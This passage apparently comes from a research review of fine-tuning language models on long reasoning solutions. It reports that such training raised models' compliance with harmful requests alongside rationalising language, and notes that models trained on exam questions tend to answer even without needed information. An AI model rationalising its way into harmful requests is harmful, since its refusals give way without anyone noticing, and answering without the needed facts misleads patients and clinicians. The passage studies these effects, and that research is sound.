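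During training on the long solutions, rationalising language and successful harmful requests rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98 across checkpoints. There was no such relationship during training on the short solutions. Ren and colleagues note that these correlations don't establish what happens inside the model.

The matched data sets also can't show whether the backtracking and checking matter, because the extra text alone may have changed the model more. The comparison covers only mathematics. Measuring refusals after training on the long programming solutions would show whether the effect depends on the subject.

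Developers who fine-tune a chat model may see a different result, because these experiments started from base models without instruction tuning or separate refusal training. They would still be wise to test refusals after any training on long reasoning, even if every example is harmless. Ordinary tests would not reveal this problem, since Qwen3-14B improved in mathematics, science and programming during the same training.

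### How far does the evidence from mathematics carry over?

The very large gains from SFT in mathematics are a poor guide to its effect in subjects that depend more on facts. Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics and programming need relatively little knowledge of the world, which makes it easier for a model to do well without pretraining. A medical question may depend on a drug interaction that a model can't learn by practising reasoning. Rejection sampling is also harder for tasks such as summarising a patient's history, because a computer can't easily check the result.

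The evidence on robustness is harder to apply to medicine, because Alkaeed and colleagues tested only rewordings. In mathematics, fine-tuned models had much more trouble with distractors and missing facts than with rewordings. Both are common in medicine, where patients mention irrelevant symptoms and test results may not have arrived. Exam questions always have a correct option, so a model trained on them gets no practice in recognising when it lacks the information to answer. The mathematics results suggest that such a model would choose an option anyway. Researchers could test this by removing the decisive finding from each question and comparing medical models with their own base models, using prompts that allow both to report missing information.
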